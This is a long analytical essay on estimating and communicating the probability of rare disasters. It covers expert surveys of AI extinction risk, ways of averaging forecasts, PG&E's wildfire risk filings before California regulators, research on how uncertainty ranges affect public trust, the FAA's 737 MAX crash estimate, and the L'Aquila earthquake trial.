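The method works best when the seed questions resemble the question that matters. Someone who can predict the pressure at which a steel test vessel bursts probably knows something about containment buildings. Rare disasters pose a further difficulty because the seed questions test only whether answers fall within the expert's range often enough, and most of the risk may lie outside that range.

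Suppose two experts both give a 90% range of 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000 a year for an accident's frequency. Both leave a 5% chance that the frequency is higher. The first thinks that in that case it would be about 1 in 5,000, which adds 0.05 × 1/5,000, or 1 in 100,000, to her average. The second thinks it would be about 1 in 10, which adds 1 in 200. The two could have identical scores on every seed question and still give estimates of the risk that differ by a factor of hundreds.

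### Probabilities of doom

Most published figures for the risk that AI destroys humanity come from individuals who have gone through no such procedure. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) collected several. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, has said 99.99%, Elon Musk around 20%, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, 10% to 25% for a catastrophic outcome. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, considers the risk much smaller than that of a nuclear holocaust. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work that led to modern AI, gave 10% to 20% in August 2026. He also told CNN that "anybody who estimates probabilities like that is really just making a wild guess."

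Some of these people are estimating the probability that everyone dies, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humans losing control of their future. The ammonia teams also meant different things by "catastrophic rupture", and one of their disagreements shrank from a factor of 20,000 to a factor of 6 once they agreed on the length of a pipe. So it is worth checking how much people still disagree about AI when they all answer the same precise question.

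The wording of a question affects the estimates experts give. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers and gave different people different versions of a question. The median answer was 5% for AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. It was 10% among those asked about this happening because people could not control AI. Losing control of AI is only one way for AI to cause such an outcome, so the second event can't be more probable than the first.

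In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies how to improve forecasts, held a tournament with more precise questions, which defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people left alive. The 169 participants were roughly half superforecasters and half experts on dangers such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. The AI experts' median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, about eight times the superforecasters' median of 0.38%. The extremes on each side were much further apart than the medians.

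The participants exchanged arguments for months, and the organisers rewarded persuasive ones, but the two groups hardly converged. The institute then ran a smaller study with 22 people chosen because they disagreed. Lohn used the figures from this study's worried and sceptical groups to illustrate belief and plausibility. After eight weeks of reading and discussion, the worried group's median had fallen from 25% to 20% and the sceptics' had risen from 0.1% to 0.12%, which narrowed the gap from a factor of 250 to about 170.

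The two sides also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. They expected that learning the outcome of the best one they found would close only about a twentieth of the gap between their estimates. They disagreed less about the next few years than about what happens afterwards, and nobody can score forecasts of that later period in time to be useful.

Scribner's article includes a survey by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of Queensland, in which experts estimated the probability of catastrophic harm from AI between 2025 and 2030 if companies continue as they are. Their average estimates were 21.5% for harm from dangerous AI capabilities, 21% for cyberattacks and weapons, and 12.8% for false information. By the end of 2030 people will know whether any of these catastrophes has happened, but one outcome for each can't show much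 about whether the estimates were good.

### Same answers, different averages

Organisers can get different overall estimates from the same expert answers, depending on how they combine them. Suppose five experts put a risk at 0.1%, 0.5%, 2%, 10% and 50%. The ordinary average is 12.5%, the median is 2% and the geometric mean of odds is 2.5%. To calculate the geometric mean of odds, the organisers convert each probability into odds, so that 50% becomes 1 to 1 and 10% becomes 1 to 9. They then multiply the five odds together, take the fifth root and convert the result back into a probability.

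If the most worried expert says 99.99% instead of 50%, the ordinary average rises to 22.5% and the geometric mean of odds to 14%, while the median stays at 2%. No rule is neutral, since the median is unaffected by how extreme the highest and lowest estimates are, and the geometric mean of odds gives great weight to anyone who is almost certain.

*Dissolving AI Risk*, a 2022 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, shows how much the choice of method can matter. It divides an AI catastrophe into six steps, such as whether anyone builds a sufficiently capable system and whether that system is hard to control. Analysts usually choose one probability for each step and multiply them. The essay instead draws each probability from a range of survey answers, multiplies the six, and repeats this many times. Most of the results are low because a single low answer makes the product low. Its headline estimate,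 about 1.6%, is a geometric mean of odds.

A case with only two steps shows where the low number comes from. Half the experts give each step a 10% chance and half give it 90%. The average for each step is 50%, so multiplying the averages gives 25%. Drawing the answers at random gives four equally likely products:

| First step | Second step | Product |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 1% |
| 10% | 90% | 9% |
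| 90% | 10% | 9% |
| 90% | 90% | 81% |

The median is 9% and the geometric mean of odds is 12.5%, but the ordinary average is still 25%, so drawing from the whole range has not lowered the expected risk. It does show that the risk is probably either small or very large, and the headline figure therefore depends on which average the author chooses.

Sampling each step separately also combines answers from different people. If the experts who say 90% for the first step also say 90% for the second, half of the experts believe the overall probability is 81% and half believe it is 1%, so the average is 41%. An analyst could defend 9%, 12.5%, 25% or 41% from the same survey.

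The ordinary average is correct for someone who has to bet on the outcome and thinks each expert is equally likely to be right, because it gives the fair odds. A different rule can make sense if the experts have separate pieces of evidence, as in Lohn's example of combining two experts. Organisers can spare readers the argument over which rule to use by publishing each person's answers to every step along with the total.

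### When agreement is evidence

If experts make independent errors, averaging more of them gets closer to the truth. If they have read the same articles and trained at the same places, part of their error is common to all of them, and averaging can't remove it. Where the errors of any two experts have a correlation of r, a panel of n experts is worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, ten experts are worth 1.8 and a hundred are worth just under 2. A panel that wants more evidence should therefore look for people with different training and sources before it looks for more people.

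Both groups in the 2022 tournament thought an AI was unlikely to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The superforecasters put the chance at about 2% and the experts at about 9%, but systems from two companies did it in July 2025. The experts were less wrong, but a reader who relied on the two groups' agreement would have been misled. One error about mathematics doesn't show that either group is wrong about extinction, but it is a reason not to assume that the risk lies between 0.38% and 3%.

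How close the answers need to be depends on the decision. The ammonia teams differed by a factor of 100 on how many people an accident might affect, but all found the imaginary town too close to the plant. The superforecasters' median of 0.38% by 2100 is about 1 in 20,000 a year, which is 50 times the British target Kent cited for an accident at a waste site that might kill about five people. Both groups' medians are therefore above that target, though they differ eightfold. A critic who thinks both groups are guessing would have to argue that both medians are at least 50 times too high, and for the same reason.

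## Whether regulation can make a company's own estimates credible: California's energy utilities

Unlike the teams that assessed the ammonia store, California's large gas and electric utilities have a stake in how high or low their estimates are, because they use estimates of their own worst accidents to justify spending that their customers pay for. They have to publish the estimates, and consumer groups and the regulator's staff then look for mistakes.

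The system grew out of a September 2010 explosion in San Bruno, near San Francisco, where a gas pipeline owned by Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) blew up and killed eight people. PG&E had wrongly recorded the pipe as seamless. State law now makes safety the top priority for gas utilities and their regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), but it also requires rates to be "just and reasonable". In 2014 the CPUC decided that large utilities should assess their main safety risks before asking customers to pay for reducing them.

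Power lines have since become the bigger worry. In 2018, PG&E's transmission lines started the Camp Fire, which killed 85 people and destroyed more than 18,000 buildings. According to the CPUC's *Order Instituting Rulemaking to Refine the Risk-Based Decision-Making Framework* (2026), preventing wildfires accounted for 27% of the revenue PG&E needed to collect in 2024 and about 19% of an average household bill.

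### From scores to dollars

Every four years, each large utility files a list of its top safety risks, with estimates and proposed measures. CPUC staff review the filing and other parties comment on it. PG&E (2024) told a workshop that its rate case, the application that settles what customers pay, comes a year after the risk filing. A yearly report then compares what the utility spent on safety with what the CPUC approved.

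For each risk, analysts multiply the likelihood of an accident by its consequence. Suppose a power line has a 1% chance each year of starting a fire that would cost $5 billion. The expected loss is

0.01 × $5 billion = $50 million a year.

A $200 million measure that halves the likelihood for 20 years would prevent $25 million of expected loss a year, or $500 million in all. Its benefit-cost ratio is 500 ÷ 200 = 2.5. If the true likelihood is a third as high, the measure prevents only $167 million and the ratio is 0.83, so it costs more than it saves. The measure breaks even at a likelihood of 0.4% a year.

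That calculation treats a dollar saved in 20 years as worth a dollar today. With a discount rate of 5%, the ratio falls from 2.5 to about 1.6. Experience won't show which likelihood is right, because by the 3/n rule the line would have to run for 300 years without such a fire before anyone could reject the figure of 1%.

Before 2022 the utilities combined deaths, power cuts and financial losses into a score, each as a percentage of some maximum. A score can show which of two precautions removes more risk per dollar, but not whether either is worth the money. In December 2022 the CPUC told the utilities to express all three in dollars. PG&E's next filing, in May 2024, was the first under the new rules.

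### PG&E's wildfire figures

PG&E estimated twelve risks for the year 2027, from dam failures to cyberattacks, and wildfire ranked first. In workshop slides, PG&E (2024) estimated that its equipment would ignite 918 fires a year if it never cut the power as a precaution. Broken equipment would start 43% of them. Trees and branches touching the lines would start only 25%, but those fires would account for 39% of the risk.

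Almost all of the risk comes from a handful of fires. A red-flag warning is the weather service's alert for dry and windy conditions:

| Outcome of an ignition | Share of ignitions | Weighted cost of each | Share of risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic fire during a red-flag warning | 0.2% | $8.0 billion | 87% |
| Catastrophic fire at another time | 0.1% | $4.1 billion | 10% |
| Everything else | 99.7% | mostly under $3 million | 3% |

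PG&E's figures imply about 2.6 catastrophic fires a year without precautionary power cuts.

The costs in the table are "weighted" because PG&E counts a dollar of catastrophic loss as more than a dollar. It expected financial losses of $3.07 billion a year. It also expected about 23 deaths (or equivalent injuries) a year, which it valued at $15.2 million each, and 222 million customer-minutes without electricity, at $3.17 each. Before weighting, these add up to about $4.1 billion. PG&E then multiplied the financial losses by 5.45, the value of the deaths by 5.34 and the value of the lost electricity by 1.48, for a total of $19.6 billion.

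PG&E took the weights from the insurance market. Small losses, which PG&E bears itself, have a weight of 1, and losses it would normally insure have a weight of 2. Catastrophic losses have a weight of 7.5, based on what PG&E pays investors to take on that risk. If investors charge $7.50 for every $1 they expect to lose, PG&E counts that $1 as $7.50.

Weights like these can matter more than the likelihood. In the example above, a weight of 5.45 would raise the benefit-cost ratio from 2.5 to 13.6. If a critic then proved that the utility had overstated the chance of a fire threefold, the ratio would still be 4.5, and the spending would still appear justified.

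PG&E does cut the power as a precaution. It switches off lines in dangerous weather, and at other times it uses sensitive settings that disconnect a line quickly when something touches it. The company expected both practices together to remove 88% of the fire risk, but the blackouts do harm of their own. The CPUC had told utilities to treat the shutoffs as risk events. PG&E (2024) maintained in its application that they are a protection against wildfire, so that their benefits and their harm both belong in the wildfire total. Depending on what one includes, PG&E's wildfire risk for 2027 is any of these:

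| What the figure counts | Risk per year |
|---|---|
| Fires without precautionary power cuts, in ordinary dollars | $4.1 billion |
| The same fires, weighted | $19.6 billion |
| Fires that remain despite the power cuts, weighted | $2.4 billion |
| The remaining fires plus the harm from the power cuts, weighted | $7.7 billion |

PG&E used a figure of $7.7 billion for wildfire when it ranked its risks. More than two-thirds of that is the cost of the blackouts used to prevent wildfires. Someone who wanted to know how likely PG&E is to start a fire that destroys their town would need to use the third row and remove the weights from it.

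### What the reviewers found

CPUC staff spent nearly six months on the filing and sent PG&E 23 data requests. In CPUC's *Evaluation Report on PG&E 2024 RAMP Application (A.)24-05-008* (2024), they concluded that the filing broadly followed the rules and that none of its faults justified rejecting it. They still found problems in every chapter.

The clearest correction was to the cost PG&E assigned to blackouts. Its figure of $3.17 a minute is an average across homes (about 6 cents), small businesses ($9.99) and larger businesses ($77.89). But the places most likely to burn are rural and have few large businesses. At the staff's request, PG&E recalculated with four regional figures, the lowest being $1.47 in areas of extreme fire threat. The wildfire total fell by 21%, from $7.7 billion to $6.0 billion. PG&E also discovered during this work that it had entered the times of past blackouts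 in Universal Time instead of California time, though it said the effect was small.

Outsiders could do their own versions of this calculation because PG&E had to hand over its spreadsheets. The Mussey Grade Road Alliance, a community group, calculated that 30% of customers in PG&E's high-risk fire areas are on stretches of line with no medium or large business, where a minute without power costs 68 cents on average. The Utility Reform Network (TURN), a consumer group, proposed using $1.83 per minute for PG&E's whole territory.

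The staff also pointed out that the move to dollars had lowered the value of a life relative to that of avoiding a blackout. PG&E's scores in 2020 had implied $100 million per life and $1 per customer-minute without power, so one death was as bad as 100 million customer-minutes. With the new figures of $15.2 million and $3.17, one death is as bad as about 4.8 million. The new values alone made measures that prevent blackouts about twenty times more valuable relative to measures that save lives.

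The staff sided with PG&E on the weights for large losses. They reasoned that PG&E passes its catastrophic losses to insurers and investors, so customers pay the premium and not the loss. TURN objected that this assigns the attitudes of large financial firms to poor households. The staff's reasoning is fair for financial losses that PG&E has insured, but it doesn't fit deaths, which PG&E also multiplied by more than five. An insurer can compensate a family, but the family still bears the death. The staff did ask PG&E to publish a second set of results without the weights.

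The largest sum at stake was $6.5 billion for burying power lines. PG&E claimed this would remove $51 billion of weighted risk, about eight times its cost. Dividing that ratio by 4.8, the average weight in PG&E's fire total, gives about 1.7. The unweighted ratio was probably higher, since buried lines also prevent blackouts, which PG&E weighted less. But at 1.7 the likelihood matters again, because if PG&E had overstated it threefold, the programme wouldn't be worth its cost.

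The Public Advocates Office, which represents customers within the CPUC, complained that PG&E had not properly compared burying lines with covering the bare wires in insulation for $1.7 billion. The staff agreed that the alternatives in the filing were often unrealistic, with ratios so poor that nobody would choose them. TURN explained how comparing ratios can mislead even when each ratio is correct. Suppose burying a mile of line costs $3 million and removes 95% of its risk, while covering it costs $1 million and removes 65%. On a dangerous mile that carries $10 million of risk, the ratio of risk removed to cost is 3.2 for burying and 6.5 for covering. If the utility plans to bury the dangerous mile and cover only a safer one that carries $2 million of risk, it will publish 3.2 for burying and 1.3 for covering.

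Nobody checked the costs at this stage, although they are the denominator of every ratio. The staff considered such a check beyond the scope of their review and left it to the rate case. A group representing industrial customers called this "a missed opportunity".

In April 2025 a CPUC judge ordered PG&E to publish results without the weights, identify which measures the law requires anyway, recalculate blackout costs by region, and stop citing "risk tolerance" as a reason for a measure until the CPUC had set a standard for it. The first order mattered most, because TURN had reported that PG&E did not intend to publish unweighted ratios in its rate case. PG&E had responded to all four orders by June. In *Decision Closing Risk Assessment and Mitigation Phase Proceeding*, a proposal that the commissioners were due to consider in March 2026, Wercinski (2026) recommended ending the case because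 PG&E had complied by supplying the information. No members of the public had sent in written comments. The parties can still dispute the numbers in the rate case, so they may know more about the wildfire estimate than they did in 2024 without agreeing on it.

### A range for the damage but not for the likelihood

While PG&E's case was under way, the CPUC was revising the rules for all the large utilities. Its *Phase 4 Decision* (2025), adopted that August, requires utilities to show the consequences of an accident as a probability distribution instead of a single average. This is an improvement for wildfires, because the average depends heavily on the worst fires.

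The CPUC had earlier recommended a "truncated power law" for these fires. In a simple version, every doubling in the size of a loss halves the chance of exceeding it, up to some maximum. If losses start at $1 billion, the average is $2.6 billion with a maximum of $10 billion, and $4.7 billion with a maximum of $100 billion. Past fires provide little evidence of where the maximum should be, so readers need to see the one the analyst chose, which they can't tell from the average alone.

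The staff had wanted distributions for likelihood too. TURN replied that it makes no sense to discuss "the probability of a probability", and PG&E called the staff's wording mathematically incorrect. They were partly right, because the staff would have represented each accident as a string of zeros and ones whose average is the likelihood, which adds no information. But Kaplan and Garrick's distinction between frequency and confidence answers TURN's objection. An analyst who can't tell whether the yearly likelihood for the line in the example is 0.33%, 1% or 3% could report all three resulting benefit-cost ratios, 0.83, 2.5 and 7.5. The CPUC left likelihood as a single number, so a utility can follow the new rules and publish only the ratio of 2.5.

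Utilities must also report their "overall residual risk", which is how much of each major risk remains after all the work done since their first risk filing. Southern California Edison objected that any reconstruction of past risk would be extremely hypothetical, and the Sempra companies, which include San Diego Gas & Electric, pointed out that the CPUC had never measured risk in absolute terms. Consumer groups answered that customers had paid for years of safety work and should see what it had achieved. The CPUC agreed with the consumer groups but accepted that the older values would be uncertain. If the Sempra companies are right, though, the new graphs will show how risk has changed much more reliably than how large it is, as American reactor regulators found with their own estimates.

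The CPUC defined risk tolerance as the most residual risk customers would accept, given the cost of reducing it further. But it set no standard, and it acknowledged that for now the measures a utility proposes imply a level of tolerance. Its staff had suggested a forum of interested parties whose consensus would represent the people of California. Almost everyone opposed that, partly because they thought the members would never agree. The utilities wanted a separate proceeding. TURN wanted no risk tolerance standard and preferred that utilities show how much risk they could remove for a given budget.

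TURN succeeded with this last request. Each utility must now work out the best set of measures for 85%, 90%, 95% and 100% of its proposed budget, which should expose measures that do little for their cost. But the utility chooses the full budget, and the CPUC calculates the other three from it. None of the four shows what customers would lose or save if the budget were cut in half.

### Who gains from a high number

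American reactor companies wanted low accident estimates, but a California utility asking for money benefits from high ones. A high estimate can still hurt the utility if a fire victim quotes it in court. Utilities normally earn a profit on what they invest in equipment, such as buried lines, but not on running costs, such as trimming trees. If shareholders fund half of an investment and regulators allow them a 10% annual return, $6.5 billion of buried lines earns them $325 million in the first year, compared with $85 million for $1.7 billion of covered wire.

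In April 2026 the CPUC opened another rulemaking, which will revisit risk tolerance and inconsistencies in the benefit-cost ratios. In comments that June, the Public Advocates Office (2026) argued that without a common standard, utilities have an incentive to choose whichever methods suit their shareholders. Its best evidence came from the CPUC staff's 2025 review of San Diego Gas & Electric. The staff found no meaningful connection between the weights the company gave to stretches of line and how risky those stretches were, and concluded that the weighting "primarily serves to increase" the benefit-cost ratios.

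The office also objected that when PG&E works on part of a line, it calculates the risk removed as if risk were spread evenly along the whole line. Suppose a ten-mile line has $10 million of risk, $9 million of it in a single wooded mile. If PG&E buries five of the other miles, it gets credit for removing $5 million of risk, when it has removed at most about $560,000. If the five miles included the wooded one, it would get too little credit. A utility that leaves the difficult miles until last will therefore appear to have removed more risk than it has.

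Several of the disputed choices in PG&E's own filing also favour burying lines. The Mussey Grade Road Alliance thought that covered wire prevents more than the 65% of fires PG&E assumed. TURN thought PG&E had exaggerated how long future shutoffs would last and underestimated how many fires shutoffs would prevent. If all these criticisms are right, PG&E undervalued every cheaper alternative to burying lines.

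These errors are weaker evidence of bias than they seem. Consumer groups want lower bills and have little reason to look for estimates that are too low, so the errors they report can't show which way the utilities' errors lean overall. The Public Advocates Office is a partial exception because it also wants utilities to take fires from transmission lines more seriously, which could raise the estimates.

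Review has improved the figures that outsiders can recalculate, like the price of a blackout, and has made the weights public. It has done much less to improve the most important number, the chance that an ignition becomes a catastrophe. Checking spreadsheets can't establish whether that chance is 3 in 1,000 or 1 in 1,000. The reviewers are also short of time. They are supposed to finish in 110 days, but the CPUC has given them about two more months for every filing since 2020.

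### Comparing the forecasts with later fires

In 2014, the CPUC first mentioned a report that would compare the promised benefits of safety work with the actual benefits. It adopted guidelines for one in August 2025. The yearly spending reports can show that a utility buried 100 miles of line, but not that this prevented any fires. The new report could also fail to show that the work prevented fires if the utility measures the benefit by rerunning its own model afterward.

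Counts of ignitions would be a better test. With 918 expected in a year, chance alone would typically move the count by about 30, or 3%, so an error of 10% should show up fairly quickly. But weather adds more variation than that, so analysts would need several years of counts and would have to compare periods with similar conditions. PG&E would also have to publish a different forecast, because the 918 is for a year in which the company never cuts the power, and nobody will ever observe such a year.

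Analysts can also use ignitions to test the ranking of lines. PG&E describes its model for local power lines as a prediction of relative risk, so later fires should start mostly on the lines that the model ranked highest. Analysts can use ignitions to test how well covered wire works, too. Suppose a set of lines would have had 100 ignitions with bare wires. There should be about 35 if covering the wires prevents 65% of ignitions, as PG&E assumes, and about 20 if it prevents 80%. Under PG&E's assumption, there would be less than a 1% chance of 20 or fewer ignitions. To estimate the 100, analysts would need data from similar lines that are still waiting to be covered.

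These comparisons could show whether the incentive to spend has shaped the estimates. Honest mistakes should sometimes be too high and sometimes too low. If the utilities keep overestimating ignitions, and keep underestimating how well the cheap measures work more than they do for the profitable ones, chance would be an unlikely explanation.

Estimates of how often catastrophic fires occur are much harder to test. If precautionary power cuts reduce the number of these fires by 88%, as they do the risk, PG&E should expect about 0.3 a year, or 1.3 over a four-year rate period. The chance of four years without one would then be 28%, compared with 66% if the true rate were a third as high, so four years without a catastrophic fire would favour the lower rate by only a little more than two to one.

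People would also have to agree beforehand on which fires count. PG&E's list of its major fires has one each in 2021, 2022 and 2024, and none in 2023. The 2021 fire, the Dixie Fire, burned 963,309 acres and 1,405 buildings, while the 2024 fire burned 19,195 acres and no buildings. PG&E notes that investigators have not settled the cause of either the 2022 or the 2024 fire.

Pooling the records of California's three large electric utilities would help test their forecasts. If each forecast 0.3 catastrophic fires a year, the chance that all three would go four years without one would be 2% if the forecasts were right and 28% if they were three times too high. But a run of wet years would reduce the risk for all three at once, so their records provide less evidence than three independent records would.

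## What publication does to readers and publishers

California's new reports may let people check a utility's forecasts years after it publishes them. When a forecast first appears, most readers can only decide whether to trust it, and publishers often fear that admitting uncertainty will make readers trust it less.

### Ranges and trust

Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested this fear in four online experiments with 4,249 people and a fifth on the BBC News website with 1,531. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or global warming. Everyone saw an estimate, such as 1,484,000 people out of work. Some also saw a range, which for unemployment was 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. Others read that the figure was uncertain and "could be somewhat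 higher or lower". They then rated their trust from 1 to 7:

| What people saw | Trust in the number | Trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate only | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Estimate and range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Estimate and a sentence about uncertainty | 3.51 | 4.19 |

Across the four online experiments, the range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations, a drop small enough that it could have been chance. The sentence lowered trust by 0.55 standard deviations, which is too large to be chance. If one reader saw only the estimate and another also saw the range, the first would trust the number more about 54% of the time, where 50% would mean the range made no difference. For the sentence, the figure is about 65%. The range had no measurable effect on trust in the people behind the number.

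Adding "between 3.7% and 4.1%" to an unemployment rate of 3.9% on the BBC website made readers see the figure as less certain but didn't reduce their trust. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) reports similar results from 10,519 people who read Covid-19 statistics. Ranges may have slightly lowered their trust in the numbers, but not in the source.

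The comparison is a little unfair because the range gives more information than the words. Someone who sees the range learns that unemployment is within about 5% of the estimate, while someone who reads "somewhat higher or lower" has to guess how far off it might be, so it makes sense for the second reader to trust the number less. When van der Bles and colleagues added only the word "estimated", people thought the number was as certain as before. Openness about uncertainty never significantly increased trust, so a publisher shouldn't expect to gain trust from it.

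In the second experiment, the researchers halved or doubled the width of the range and changed the sentence's wording to match. Readers did not see the number as significantly more uncertain when the range was wider. They trusted the narrowest range slightly more than the middle one, but their trust in the widest didn't clearly differ from their trust in either. If people read disaster estimates in the same way, a publisher who gives a range half as wide as it should be will lose no trust, at least until something goes wrong.

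It is unclear how far these findings apply to disasters. The unemployment range was 5% either way, for a figure that statisticians measure regularly, whereas Siu and colleagues' range for core damage in American reactors spans a factor of 80. The experiments covered present facts, and the researchers acknowledge that people may react differently to uncertainty about the future or about frightening subjects.

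*Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes some older studies of how people react to ranges for environmental health risks. In the first, most people thought a government that discussed a range was being honest. In a follow-up, equal numbers agreed and disagreed that it was honest, and about a third thought the range made the government seem less competent. A later analysis of several studies found that 25–49% of people took ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8–20% took them as a sign of the opposite. Publishers of disaster probabilities should therefore expect a range to put some readers off, but probably to reassure more.

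### "Very unlikely"

The UN's climate panel, the IPCC, expresses probabilities in words. "Likely" means at least 66%, and "very likely" means at least 90%. David Budescu and colleagues gave people in 24 countries eight sentences from an IPCC report and asked what probability the authors had in mind. *Probability judgments under ambiguity and conflict* reports that the participants' answers were closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* says that showing people the IPCC's conversion table helped only slightly, and that some people put the terms in the wrong order.

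Readers seem to understand probabilities better when the numbers are in the sentence itself. *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes* describes an experiment in which 1,202 people read an imaginary intelligence assessment that used NATO's probability terms. People who saw numerical ranges, with or without the words, understood the intended probabilities significantly better than those who saw only the words.

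Words are even less suitable for rare disasters. On the IPCC scale, "very unlikely" covers everything up to 10%. If a reader takes it to mean 5%, and the true chance of the accident is 1 in 100,000, she overestimates the chance by a factor of 5,000 even though she read the term correctly. The lowest category on the scale goes up to 1%, so it would include nearly every accident probability that reactor engineers argue about. *Verbal probabilities* points out that readers also interpret the same word differently depending on how bad the outcome is. "Unlikely" may therefore suggest one probability for a small leak and another for a meltdown.

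These scales don't separate 1 in 1,000 from 1 in a million, so experiments based on them can't show whether readers would notice the difference if they saw the numbers. Multiplying a tiny probability by the size of the fleet gives the expected number of accidents, which is easier to grasp. The American aviation regulator did this calculation in 2018 but didn't publish the result.

### Fifteen crashes

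In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed after a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, software that automatically pushed the aircraft's nose down. On 7 November the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued an emergency directive reminding pilots how to respond. On 3 December the agency's analysts estimated what would happen if pilots had the directive but Boeing never corrected the software.

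The FAA expected more than 15 fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes and over 2,900 deaths. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* gives this estimate for a fleet of 4,800 aircraft over 30 years, while Marco Eagle's *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019) gives 15.4 crashes over about 45 years. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a correction, which it expected by July 2019. In March 2019 a second MAX crashed, in Ethiopia, bringing the total number of deaths to 346.

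Fifteen crashes sounds like an obvious reason to ground the aircraft, and the committee described the estimate as one fatal crash every two years. But that is an average for a fleet that Boeing had mostly not built yet. Taking the committee's 30 years, the estimate covers

4,800 × 30 = 144,000 aircraft-years,

or one crash per 9,400 aircraft-years. Only 387 of the aircraft were in service by March 2019, and at that rate they would have a crash about every 24 years. If an average of 400 aircraft flew for the seven months until Boeing's expected correction, the chance of another crash in that time was about 2.5%, or 1 in 40. With a 45-year life it was about 1 in 60.

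A 1 in 40 chance of killing nearly 190 people is still a serious risk, but it is easier to see how officials could have accepted that than fifteen crashes. The bigger problem was that the analysts based the figure on an assumption that 99 out of 100 crews would respond correctly to the fault. AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019) adds that crews had to respond within ten seconds. In 2012 one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken longer than that in a simulator and had called the result "catastrophic". The committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA about this.

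The expected number of crashes is proportional to the share of crews that fail. If the rest of the analysis was right, the chance of another crash before July 2019 was:

| Crews that fail to respond in time | Chance of another crash |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2.5% |
| 1 in 10 | 22% |
| 1 in 2 | 71% |

The second crash came fourteen weeks after the analysis. The chance of a crash that soon was about 1% if 1 in 100 crews failed and nearly 40% if half did, so this single accident was strong evidence against the assumed rate of 1 in 100.

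The public learned about the estimate much later. *The Wall Street Journal* reported parts of it in July 2019, according to ProgramBusiness' *FAA Knew Boeing's 737 MAX Was Risky but Allowed Flights*, and the committee released the document at a hearing on 11 December. The FAA's head, Steve Dickson, defended the decision not to ground the aircraft. Aerospace America reported that the agency had believed the emergency directive was enough. The FAA refused to say which of its leaders had known about the estimate, and its top safety official, Ali Bahrami, told the committee's staff that he wasn't familiar with the details.

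It is hard to know what earlier publication would have changed. A headline about fifteen crashes might well have forced the FAA to ground the aircraft, though largely because readers would have misunderstood when the crashes were expected. Peter DeFazio, the committee's chairman, said at the time that similar analyses of other aircraft had predicted up to ten fatal accidents, but most readers would not have known this. The FAA could have avoided the misunderstanding by publishing the 1 in 40 figure instead, but that might have reassured people who should have been worried.

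Publishing the assumption about crews would probably have done more good. Pilots were already angry that Boeing had not told them about the software. At a November 2018 meeting with Boeing, an official of the American Airlines pilots' union complained that the Lion Air crew hadn't known it was on the aircraft. Pilots and airlines with simulators could have tested whether 99 out of 100 crews would respond in ten seconds, and Boeing employees who remembered the 2012 test could have objected. It is unclear whether they would have done this within fourteen weeks.

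The US transportation department's inspector general later recommended that the FAA document how it makes urgent safety decisions, such as whether to ground a fleet, and review the numerical limits it uses. The FAA agreed, according to HSToday. Better records would help investigators after a crash, but passengers can't use them to decide whether to board unless the FAA publishes them.

### Blame, lawsuits and lost customers

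An expert who speaks publicly about a possible disaster can end up in court if it happens. In March 2009, a government commission on major risks met in the Italian city of L'Aquila to discuss a series of small tremors in the area. Six days later, an earthquake killed 309 people. Prosecutors charged six scientists and Bernardo De Bernardinis, the deputy head of Italy's civil protection department, over 29 of the deaths. Eos reports that the prosecutors accused the seven of assessing the risk inadequately and falsely reassuring the public.

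In 2012 a court sentenced all seven defendants to six years in prison. It also ordered them to pay more than €9 million in damages, according to News Sniffer's *L'Aquila earthquake scientists win appeal*. An appeal court cleared the scientists in 2014 and cut De Bernardinis's sentence to two years. Italy's highest court upheld both decisions in November 2015, as Physics Today's *Italian scientists acquitted in L'Aquila earthquake case* (2015) reports.

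The prosecution was about how the defendants reassured the public as well as how they assessed the earthquake risk. Physics World reports that the trial judge blamed them for uncritically taking part in a "media operation". Only De Bernardinis, who had played down the danger in public, still stood convicted after the appeals. Scientists around the world had protested that nobody can predict earthquakes, and critics warned that experts would stop giving risk assessments if they could be imprisoned for them.

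Publishing a probability might have been safer than offering reassurance. Suppose a series of tremors raises the chance of a strong earthquake in the next week from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000. An official could truthfully say that the danger is a hundred times higher than usual, or that there is a 99.9% chance of no strong earthquake. Residents who hear only the second statement may stay in a weak building they would otherwise have left for a few nights. If the official publishes both the usual and the current probability, residents can decide for themselves whether to leave, and an earthquake that week would not prove the official wrong. An expert might still prefer to say nothing, because the six scientists spent years fighting the case before the courts cleared them.

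Companies have a financial version of the same problem. Suppose a company thinks it has a 1% chance each year of an accident that would cost it $500 million in damages. If it publishes that estimate and keeps operating, its lawyers expect a court to award victims twice as much, because they could show that the company knew the risk. Publication then costs the company an expected

0.01 × $500 million = $5 million a year.

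A company that publishes an estimate may also lose customers to a competitor that is just as dangerous but has published nothing. It can avoid both problems by keeping the estimate secret, never making one, or choosing assumptions that produce a lower number. Public agencies face this pressure too, as the reassuring summary of the 1975 Reactor Safety Study showed.

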